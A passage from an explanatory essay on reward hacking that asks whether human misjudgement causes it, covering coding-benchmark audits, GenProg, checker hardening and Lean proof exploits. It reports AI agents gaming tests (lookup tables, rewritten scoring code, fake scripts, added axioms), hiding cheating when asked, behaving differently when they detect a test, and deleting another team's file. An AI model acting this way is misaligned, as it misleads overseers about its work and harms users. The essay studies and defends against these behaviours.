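An audit by Cursor, which makes coding software, suggests otherwise. Rogero reports that Cursor had another model review 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix. The tasks and surrounding software were different, and Opus could find existing answers in Cursor's runs. Cheating rates seem to depend heavily on such details, so a clean result in one environment is weak evidence about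 another.

Unlike the other cheats, copying produces good code. If an agent installs the fix that the project's own programmers wrote, the bug is gone and the passing result is correct. The score is misleading only as a measure of whether the agent could have found the fix itself.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, and give the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models are from the tracker's front page. The other four are from a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

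| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than cheating on tests, so they are not comparable with METR's figures for o3. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan also counts overstepping a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

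The rates may also be low partly because models recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. On a broader set of tasks, peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, whereas Gray Swan found that they cheated equally often.

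The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, describes AISI's tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, so o3's frankness about its plan may not be typical of later models.

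Despite these doubts, Gray Swan's figures show a large spread, with the worst model cheating almost 80 times as often as the best. The developers of these models presumably all use automated rewards. If so, automated scoring does not by itself determine how often a model cheats, and other training choices must matter a great deal.

### The case against human error as the root

Set out as an argument, the challenge to the human-evaluation explanation is short:

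1. Special-casing tests, rewriting scoring code and hunting for the answer are reward hacking.
2. An automated checker scored the output, and no person did.
3. So reward hacking can occur without any person misjudging the output.

The first premise holds for at least some of the cases. SpecBench's half-integrated databases are doubtful examples of reward hacking, but an agent that replaces its own scoring function is reward hacking by any definition. The second premise is true of the tests described here. People wrote those tests, but whether that makes a test a kind of human judgement is a separate dispute.

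The conclusion contradicts only the claim that fallible judges are necessary for AI misbehaviour, which none of the essays behind the explanation made. That claim was already false before coding agents existed. Rogero recalls a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. METR points out that this program had no general knowledge of what its designers intended, so it could not have known it was cheating. Coding agents are a more serious problem for the explanation because some of them can state the user's intention correctly and still act against it. This is close to the behaviour that Cotra traced mainly to human feedback.

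If the conclusion holds, some reward hacking has a source other than human error, so human error cannot be the single root of reward hacking, sycophancy and deception. It could still be the main cause of the last two.

Most of these studies test the human-evaluation explanation only indirectly, because it is about training and they observed models after training had finished. METR notes in a footnote that o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations. It treats the cheating as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat for reward earlier, in environments that presumably resembled the tests. *Coding or Cheating?* likewise calls the search for answers a shortcut that models learned in leaky training environments, but it does not test this by training models. Companies train these models on a mixture of human and automated rewards that outsiders cannot see. Human raters could have taught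 the same habit if they had approved programs that only appeared to pass their tests.

A trained model's behaviour also depends on what it has just read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Training cannot explain that increase, which came from what the agents had read, so one cannot tell from high cheating rates alone which rewards a developer used.

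Comparisons between models implicate reinforcement learning in reward hacking, though not specifically its automated part. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models exploited the literal wording of their instructions. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Zhao and colleagues cite that work as showing a rise from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning.

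The most direct evidence is a set of notes that OpenAI's models wrote to themselves during training, which Baker and colleagues published in 2025 and Rogero reprints. One contains a plan to make a verification function always return "true", and another a decision to skip the real work because the tests only call the main function and check what it returns. The SpecBench experiment that produced the fake compiler involved no training, but selection by an automated score still favoured a cheat over honest work, where the researchers could see it. A cleaner test would change only the checker and keep the rest of the training the same, as the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba has tried to do.

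This and the arithmetic of the median example are enough to conclude that an automated reward can reinforce cheating even when no person misjudges anything. It is much less certain how much of the cheating in released models comes from such rewards.

### Faulty evaluators of any kind

The claim that AI misbehaviour stems from fallible human judgement can naturally be broadened to include any fallible verifier, meaning anything that checks an agent's work. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), by the Qwen team, treats every verifier as a proxy for what the user intended. According to Rogero, the team found that reward hacking became more common as coding agents became too capable for their verifiers to check.

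Rogero's own report, published in September 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests as all proxies that miss part of what people want. Rogero gives this as the reason models learn to reward hack. In one of the report's examples, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them excessively.

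METR reached a similar view a year earlier. After seeing o3 cheat automated scoring programs, it expected similar behaviour in any reinforcement learning setting. Where there was no automated score, it expected a model to learn to convince the judge that its answer was good instead of doing what the user wanted.

Combined, these remarks give the imperfect-evaluation explanation, which changes the first two steps of the human version:

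1. Training rewards the outputs that an evaluator scores highly.
2. The evaluator, whether a person, a model or a program, regularly rewards some work that it should not.

The other two steps, from optimisation to the three kinds of misbehaviour, stay the same. The human-evaluation explanation then becomes the special case in which the evaluator is a person or a model trained on people's verdicts. None of the three sources states all four steps. METR and the Qwen team mainly discuss reward hacking, and linking a faulty test suite to flattery requires a further argument.

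If people's mistakes created the pressure to cheat, the cheats should be ones that people miss. Under the wider explanation, any evaluator's mistakes can create that pressure, so the cheats should be ones that the particular evaluator misses, even if they are obvious to everyone else. METR's cases fit the wider explanation. METR reports that a glance at o3's code was generally enough to see that it did not work, so a person reading the code would have rejected it, but the scoring program checked only the result.

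Imperfect evaluation explains copied answers less well. When a test suite passes a copied fix, its result is correct, and no test of the finished code could reveal where the fix came from. The explanation covers this case only if an evaluator counts as imperfect for ignoring how the agent did the work. Rogero stretches the idea further by including a medical system that learned to detect pneumonia from chest scans. It had partly learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on scans from elsewhere. This could have happened even if every diagnosis it trained on was correct.

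## Whether an automated test is human judgement in another form

A defender of the human-evaluation explanation could answer all these cases by saying that a test suite is a human judgement about good work, made in advance and written down. Somebody wrote the three median tests, decided they were enough, and left a program to apply them. On this view, if a lookup table passes, the person who wrote the tests misjudged, but did so earlier than a rater would have.

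An automated test can sometimes fairly be described as human judgement in another form. Wen and colleagues, for example, chose their two unit tests to stand in for human verdicts. But defending the claim this way changes the first step of the original argument, in which training rewards outputs that human judges approve of. Training now rewards outputs that pass a test approved by a person who may never have seen the outputs. So the defence works only if people wrongly approve tests for the same reason that they wrongly approve work.

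### Repairs that deleted the feature

In an older case, people wrote the tests and no language model was involved. GenProg repaired software automatically. Given a faulty program and a test suite that exposed the fault, it tried random changes, favoured the versions that passed more tests, and looked for one that passed them all. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the code changes, or patches, that GenProg had proposed.

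| GenProg's patches | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 414 |
| Gave the right output on every test in the suite | 110 |
| Of those 110, amounted to a single deletion or early exit | 104 |
| Correct | 5 |

The five correct patches fixed two of the 105 defects.

Typically, one test triggered a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so GenProg could pass by removing the feature. For example, the image library libtiff had a faulty check for numbers too large to store. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. To see how often deletion was enough to pass such tests, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. Kali passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly fixed 3 of them, while GenProg passed the tests for 18 and correctly fixed 2.

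They also corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. Once they added tests that exposed those too, it produced none. The better tests eliminated the wrong patches but led to no additional correct repairs, perhaps because the changes GenProg could make rarely included a correct one.

### Author, reviewer and auditor

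Human limits can contribute to reward hacking in three ways. The person who writes a test may fail to foresee an exploit. A reviewer may have no time to read the work, which is why a test replaces reading. An auditor who checks the results afterwards may miss the cheating.

GenProg's test authors were mostly software developers who had written the tests for their own use. Qi and colleagues point out that a thin test suite can be adequate for people who understand the program and want it to work, yet inadequate for an automatic search. Modern coding benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, notes that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro came from ordinary collaboration between programmers, who wrote them to check one specific change. Someone who later uses such a test to grade a model may be making a mistake, but it is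 hard to blame the test's author for it.

Even a test author who expects cheating has to imagine a particular cheat before guarding against it. KernelBench, a benchmark of routines for graphics chips, measures speed by dividing a reference routine's running time by that of the model's routine. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, told to find exploits, that searched the computer's memory for the reference routine and made it do useless extra work. The benchmark then reported a 93,862-fold speedup. This agent had read the scoring code. Agents that had not read it did not find the trick in any of 49 attempts.

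A rater who rewards flattery and a test writer whose test can be exploited both show human limits, but of different kinds. The rater sees the flattering answer and likes it, out of a weakness for certain kinds of bad work. The test writer would probably reject the exploit on sight, but has never seen it and failed to imagine what a search through a vast number of programs might turn up.

An AI may also write the test. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how the Qwen team built 807,693 training environments from public code. For each one, an AI agent wrote a script to check whether a bug was fixed, using either the project's existing tests or new ones the agent wrote. The script had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. Some agents cheated to meet this requirement, writing scripts that searched the source files for the text of the known fix and never ran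 the program. In a trial on 320 code changes, Claude Sonnet 4's scripts told the two versions apart in 85.6% of cases, and did so without such shortcuts in 75.6%. Another language model checked the scripts for shortcuts and rejected those that used them. If a flawed script gets through, someone defending the claim that human judgement is the root cause has to blame whoever designed the process, and that person's decisions are a further step away from judging an AI's answer.

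Reviewers are limited by time. Zhao and colleagues observe that agents now write more code than any developer can properly review, which leaves the test suite as the only check. *The Verification Horizon* describes expert review as faithful to what people want and hard to game, but impossible to scale. If a developer sampled eight answers in each of those 807,693 environments and a programmer spent ten minutes on every answer, the review would take roughly 1.1 million hours, or more than 500 years of full-time work.

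Lack of time also hurts raters, like the evaluators who had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. This is the strongest argument for a shared limit. But when a reviewer never opens the file, training exploits the mistakes of whatever replaced the reviewer, not mistakes in a hurried human verdict.

The auditor is much more like the flattered judge, since both see bad work and accept it. Qi and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which developers answered maintenance questions about GenProg's patches. The study concluded that people could maintain these patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. It gives no indication that any developer noticed the patches were wrong. METR also found its own audits incomplete. It looked for cheats in runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet both by inspecting unusually high scores and by using a language model monitor. The inspection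 missed two cases that the monitor caught, and the monitor missed one that the inspection caught.

However, an auditor's mistake usually comes too late to cause the cheating. GenProg, for example, had already selected its patches when the developers read them. Poor auditing explains why people keep using a bad test, but not why a search or a training run exploits it. The exception is when developers use the auditor's findings to penalise cheating during training. The auditor is then an evaluator, and METR warns that such penalties would favour cheats too subtle to catch. If the auditors were people, this would be the mechanism that the human-evaluation explanation describes.

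### What a flawless author could fix

How much a checker's author is to blame for its failure depends on the cause. NIST, the US standards agency, says an evaluation's tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. Checkers fall short of this in at least four ways, and writing them better would not fix all four.

| Source of failure | Example | Could a flawless author remove it? |
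|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | A routine gains speed by rounding its results more coarsely, and nobody has said how much accuracy matters | Only if somebody has decided what they want |
| Finite coverage | Three tests for a function that must handle any list | No, if the possible inputs are unlimited |
| Software bugs | A scoring program counts a crash as a pass | Yes |
| Poor protection of tests or answers | An agent can edit the tests or read the answer key | Mostly |

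*The Verification Horizon* argues that intent is unclear by nature, because people often cannot say everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out. When the person does know what they want, a careful author can correct a careless instruction or, in mathematics, a misstated theorem. But if the user has never considered how to trade speed against accuracy, even a flawless author has no existing preference to write down.

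Expert review has not eliminated flawed tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems to select 500, and that the selected set still contained flawed tests. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Many of these faults would make a test reject good work, such as hidden tests that enforce requirements missing from the instructions. Engineers identified thin test coverage, which lets bad work through, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

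GenProg's scoring had plain software bugs. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only whether the program had exited with the code that conventionally signals success, and ignored its output. The script that tested the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the version it had just patched. A patch could therefore crash the script, and the scoring program counted the crash as a pass. A careful author could have fixed all of these bugs, so the defence is most convincing here.

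The PHP test was also poorly protected, since the work being tested could interfere with it. This weakness is common. In their work on KernelBench and similar benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues told leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks and found that the models could pass 323 of them (16%) dishonestly. An overlapping team later put the share at 22%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. An agent replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected lines.

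Repairing the checkers removes much of this problem, though the results vary. Zhong and colleagues had one AI agent repeatedly attack each checker while another patched it. On KernelBench, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%, and the stricter checkers also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%. One Terminal Bench task could not be fixed because it required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which looks identical to an ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

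Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) went further in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They moved the checker to a separate environment that the agent could not touch, then measured how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded in cheating on 102 Terminal Bench tasks when told to try.

| State of the checker | Opus 5 cannot read the checker | Opus 5 can read the checker |
|---|---|---|
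| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Moved, then repeatedly attacked and patched | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Honest attempts succeeded about as often as before. Separating the checker therefore helped a lot against an agent that had to guess what it checked, but hardly at all against one that could look. Isolation does not stop an agent that has read the checks from writing work that satisfies them and nothing more. The models were told to cheat, so these figures measure the opportunity to cheat and are little evidence of how often models would do so unprompted.

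### A perfect author and a competent reader

Suppose the person writing the median tests makes no mistakes. The instructions are clear, the scoring program has no bugs, and the agent cannot alter anything. If the agent can see the tests, it can still pass any finite number of them with a lookup table that has one entry per test. This would be true even if the test writer had unlimited intelligence. Passing the tests guarantees that the lookup table is a correct solution only if the task has so few possible inputs that the tests can cover them all.

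More tests make the cheat less attractive. With 3,000 tests, sorting the list is far less work than writing out the table. But an agent will sometimes do a lot of work to avoid the real task, as with the 2,900-line fake compiler in SpecBench.

The defender may object that a perfect author would have hidden the tests or generated new lists for every run. Either would defeat this lookup table, so an author who could have done so and didn't made a mistake. But some wrong programs will pass any finite set of hidden tests. Hiding the tests makes those programs harder to find on purpose, but a model can still arrive at one by accident and earn the reward, which is a limit of testing however good the author is.

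Suppose instead that the tests stay the same, but a competent programmer reads every solution before it is scored. The programmer sees three "if" statements and rejects the lookup table. In the batch of eight answers from the median example, only the two correct functions now score 1, so the average drops from 0.375 to 0.25. The lookup table's advantage changes from +0.625 to −0.25, so training makes it rarer. The correct functions' advantage rises to +0.75.

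Both versions of the example have the same tests, test author and model. The only difference is that one adds human judgement of the output, which removes the failure. If fallible human judgement of AI work were the source of this cheat, adding more of it should not have helped. The person is a better judge than the tests here, and the cheat succeeded because no person was judging the output. METR remarked that it could usually spot o3's broken code at a glance, which suggests that many real cases are similar.

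In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Most had passed the SWE-bench tests. After adjusting for inconsistency among the reviewers, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the changes that had passed. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code.

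Many of the rejections were about style, which the tests weren't designed to measure, and the agents had no chance to revise their work as a human contributor would. The reviewers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. So people judge code inconsistently, but they do catch failures that tests miss.

### Cheats that a reader would miss

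The defender can still reasonably reply that a three-line lookup table is an easy case, and that a competent reader might well approve a subtler cheat. METR itself says that recognising some of o3's cheats took careful reading and familiarity with the task, and that it can take specialist knowledge to tell a clever optimisation from a fragile trick. It expects cheats to become harder to recognise as models improve. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the incorrect programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote are cheats of this subtler kind.

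This shows that human reading would not stop all reward hacking, but not that human misjudgement causes a cheat that nobody read. When a subtle cheat passes an automated test, the test's error is enough to earn the reward. A human reader would also have missed the cheat, but that would have mattered only if someone had been reading. If the cheat was crude, a reader would have caught it.

No one has measured what share of the cheats rewarded in training would be caught by a competent reader. That share could fall, because developers have good reason to remove the obvious cheats first. If experts also miss most of the remaining cheats, replacing tests with people would no longer help much, and the human-evaluation explanation would describe coding agents better than it does now.

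### The price of blaming the maker

The defender can still insist that every flaw in a tool is an error by its maker. This preserves the claim that human error is always involved, but makes it impossible to test, because every checker, sensor and answer key has a maker. Even the thermostat beside the hot lamp would count as a case of fallible human judgement, since somebody put it there.

If an automated test counts as human judgement, the explanation also no longer makes predictions, because it fits a cheat that anyone would notice as well as one that fools every expert. It doesn't help identify what to fix either. Zeng and colleagues reduced successful cheating by putting the checker out of the agent's reach and patching it, without anyone having to become a better judge of AI output.

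A more modest version of the defence would keep some content by blaming the author only for exploits that a competent person, knowing that the test would train or select AI systems, could have foreseen and prevented. The libtiff scripts would count against whoever decided to use them for automatic repair. The three median tests would count against their author only if the author could have hidden some of them from the agent. Researchers could test this version by having people of different skill write checkers for the same tasks and training a model on each set. Cheating should then fall as skill rises. But the relevant skill would be test design, and an author could be very good at that and still be easy to flatter.

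## Cheating when the checker is almost perfect: computer-checked proof

A mathematical proof can cover every list that a median function might receive, which no finite number of tests can do. Mathematicians and programmers can write a claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program then checks each step. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work or on a sample of inputs. If reward hacking needed a judge who could be fooled or an incomplete set of tests, it should not occur with computer-checked proofs.

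### What the kernel certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write such proofs. A formal statement in Lean is a claim in exact notation, with every term defined. For the median function, someone might require that for every non-empty list $L$ the result $m$ satisfies

$$\#\{x \in L : x \le m\} \ge \frac{|L|}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{x \in L : x \ge m\} \ge \frac{|L|}{2}$$

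In words, at least half of the entries are no larger than $m$, and at least half are no smaller. A proof is a chain of steps, each following by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. The lookup table from the median example cannot be proved to meet this condition, because it returns nothing for [3, 1, 4].

People and models rarely write out every step of a proof. They write short commands, which a large body of software called the front end expands into a complete proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that proof against the statement. If the proof holds, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the stock of results that later proofs may use. A mistake in the front end normally does no harm, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof that results.

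*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses how narrow this guarantee is. The kernel certifies only that a particular proof establishes a particular formal statement. Errors can still come from a bug in the kernel, from the software that passes proofs to it and reports the result, or from translating the intended claim into a formal statement.

The median formula above has a translation error. For [5, 9, 7, 1], any number from 5 to 7 satisfies it, although the expected answer is 6. The function that took the upper of the two middle values failed one of the original three tests, but it would now have a complete and valid proof.

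### Proofs that never reached the kernel

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Within days of its release in spring 2025, Lean users found that at least three of its published proofs were invalid. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced them to a bug in the front end of DeepSeek's old version of Lean. A combination of commands made Lean drop an error message. The theorem never entered the environment and the kernel never checked it, yet Lean showed no errors or warnings.

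Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classified this as a user-interface bug, because nobody could have used the false theorem to prove anything else. Newer versions of Lean already blocked the original combination, and the developers fixed a surviving variant within days of Zhu's report.

Rute (2025) writes in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that DeepSeek had relied on a single tool to check its proofs. Recompiling the proofs would not have exposed the problem, and neither would Lean's usual rechecking program, since there was no theorem for it to recheck. Checking which axioms the theorem rested on would have worked, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed.

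The most likely explanation is that training rewarded this trick, but nobody has confirmed it. If DeepSeek scored the model's attempts in training with the same tool, every such non-proof earned full marks. Rute also found it suspicious that DeepSeek had described part of the trick as common in the smaller version of the model, and a habit that common is probably not a coincidence. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the case as an example of what provers trained by reinforcement learning will do with any loophole that earns reward. But none of these people examined the training run. Someone could settle the matter by counting how often the trick appeared at successive stages of training.

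Invalid proofs of this kind seem to be rare. Rute expected DeepSeek's score on miniF2F, a collection of 488 school and competition problems, to change by a single problem. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited 438 released proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by a rival model, Kimina-Prover. All 635 passed the kernel-level check, although accepting eleven of Kimina-Prover's also required trusting Lean's compiler, which turns Lean code into machine code. DeepSeek may have replaced its faulty miniF2F proof before the audit. For a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the files released as miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with placeholders instead of proofs.

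### A bug in the kernel itself

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that the kernel accepted. The proof was invalid because it exploited a gap in how the kernel checked certain data type definitions. The same gap would have let someone prove any statement.

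skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what followed. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a few lines and reported the bug on July 28, and the developers proposed a fix an hour later. The fault lay in the program and not in the mathematical theory behind it. The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. That took a second, unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had just fixed. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

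The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that the bug also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Six days earlier, they had fixed a different kernel bug, which comparator would have stopped. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found that bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

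Another bug appeared outside the kernel. Lean has an optional command that accepts the result of running compiled code instead of building a proof the kernel can check step by step. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text-handling function that gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. The company used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have shown that it depended on trusting the compiler.

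These cases show that strong models can help people find holes in a proof checker. They provide little evidence about training, because people were looking for the holes or published them, and nobody has reported a training run in which exploiting one earned a reward. But if a developer trained a model against a version of Lean with an undiscovered hole, any attempt that happened to hit the hole would score as a success.

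### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also solved a miniF2F problem that did not mean what its authors intended. The original asks a student to suppose that

$$\left(11^{1/4}\right)^{3x-3} = \frac{1}{5}$$

and to find the value of a similar expression. In the Lean version, 1/4 was a division of whole numbers, which Lean rounds down to 0. Since 11 to the power 0 is 1, the left side equals 1 for every $x$, and the problem began by assuming that 1 equals 1/5. Any conclusion follows from a false assumption, so the theorem was true and almost trivial to prove.

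Zhu reported this in *ProverBench* (2025), a discussion that Rute opened about another faulty benchmark. DeepSeek's model had proved the theorem from the contradiction, whereas Kimina-Prover had failed to solve it. Zhu suspected that reinforcement learning had taught DeepSeek's model to recognise and use such misstatements, but the evidence for that is thin. Looking for a contradiction in the assumptions is an ordinary technique in mathematics, and the proof was valid, so the model may simply have done what it was asked.

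Misstatements are much more common than invalid proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or assumptions that nothing could satisfy. Many versions share problems, so one fault can count several times, and half of the 398 come from a single benchmark whose problem files contained unsound axioms. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how many distinct problems are faulty.

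Some faults come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives zero. Others are omissions, such as a formal statement that left out the condition that a space has finitely many dimensions. Another included the inequality to be proved but left out the second half of the problem, which was to find when the two sides are equal.

A misstatement can also make a problem harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 faulty statements that were impossible to prove and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover solved two, after both had solved none of the originals. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault may therefore produce a plausible total score because the errors offset each other.

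Software has trouble catching faults that depend on meaning. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for them in 92 problems, it found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Yang and colleagues used a cruder method, which scored how similar the informal and formal versions of each problem were. It flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as mismatched. That is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotation, but the two methods may have flagged different problems.

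Sometimes nobody notices that a problem has been misstated until a machine solves it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which mathematicians have been translating into Lean. An AI system called Aristotle proved the Lean version of Problem 124, but the proof was trivial because the formal statement was weaker than Erdős's question. The proof was correct, and no software bug was involved.

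### When the model writes the statement

In all these cases someone else had written the statement. A model that writes both the statement and the proof can cheat more easily by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom and "proving" it in one step, which Lean will accept. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would do this on 303 logic problems in English in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*. Each problem gave premises and a conclusion, and the model had to translate them into Lean and prove the conclusion true or false, or answer that it was uncertain.

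When the models wrote statement and proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. When the models could choose which answer to prove, their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time. When the researchers assigned them an answer to prove, correct or not, the models reported failure in 40–76% of cases. Among the wrong answers that an LLM judge examined, a hint that a literal translation might not be enough raised the share resting on an unfaithful translation from 16% (12 of 75) to 35% (17 of 49), though these counts are small.

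The researchers then had the model translate the problem first and prove the conclusion in a second step, without changing the translation. GPT-5 broke this rule by adding axioms in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion itself, and usually after an honest attempt had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, and its unfaithful outputs came from the translation step. In one problem, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. The two are equivalent only with the added premise that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it were already the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, got stuck, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain"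 instead of presenting the result as a proof.

Comparing the two steps exposes an added axiom. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation left no such trace, and the LLM judge missed it. The finding of no systematic cheating therefore applies only to cheating that these methods could detect.

The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that models exploit every gap in a checker. One likely reason for it is that the models could answer "uncertain" or report failure. In ImpossibleBench, instructions that offered a similar option greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating on short problems. Kim and colleagues also tested finished models without training them, so the models received no reward for an accepted proof. Training that rewards only accepted proofs gives a model no credit for admitting that it is stuck.

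### What strong checking makes possible

Despite these holes, formal proof lets people rely on work that no human judge could assess. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Trail of Bits notes that Anthropic has since announced a complete Lean version by its model Claude, which runs to 13 million lines. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about five months, but the kernel can check every step without anyone reading it.

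People still have to read the statement, which is short even when the proof is long. Mathematicians can examine what a statement means in Lean separately from any proof of it. For example, Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of a certain function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of one half. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, written as part of a project for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

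Similar checking works for software. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs together with proofs that each program meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do for every input. A verifier breaks the specification into separate facts to prove, called proof obligations, and reports which ones the submission leaves unproved.

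A model rewarded for satisfying the verifier can cheat by changing the question. It can weaken what the program promises, exclude the difficult inputs, or tell the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore added an audit program that compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for such assumptions. They set the rewards so that cheating never paid:

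| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
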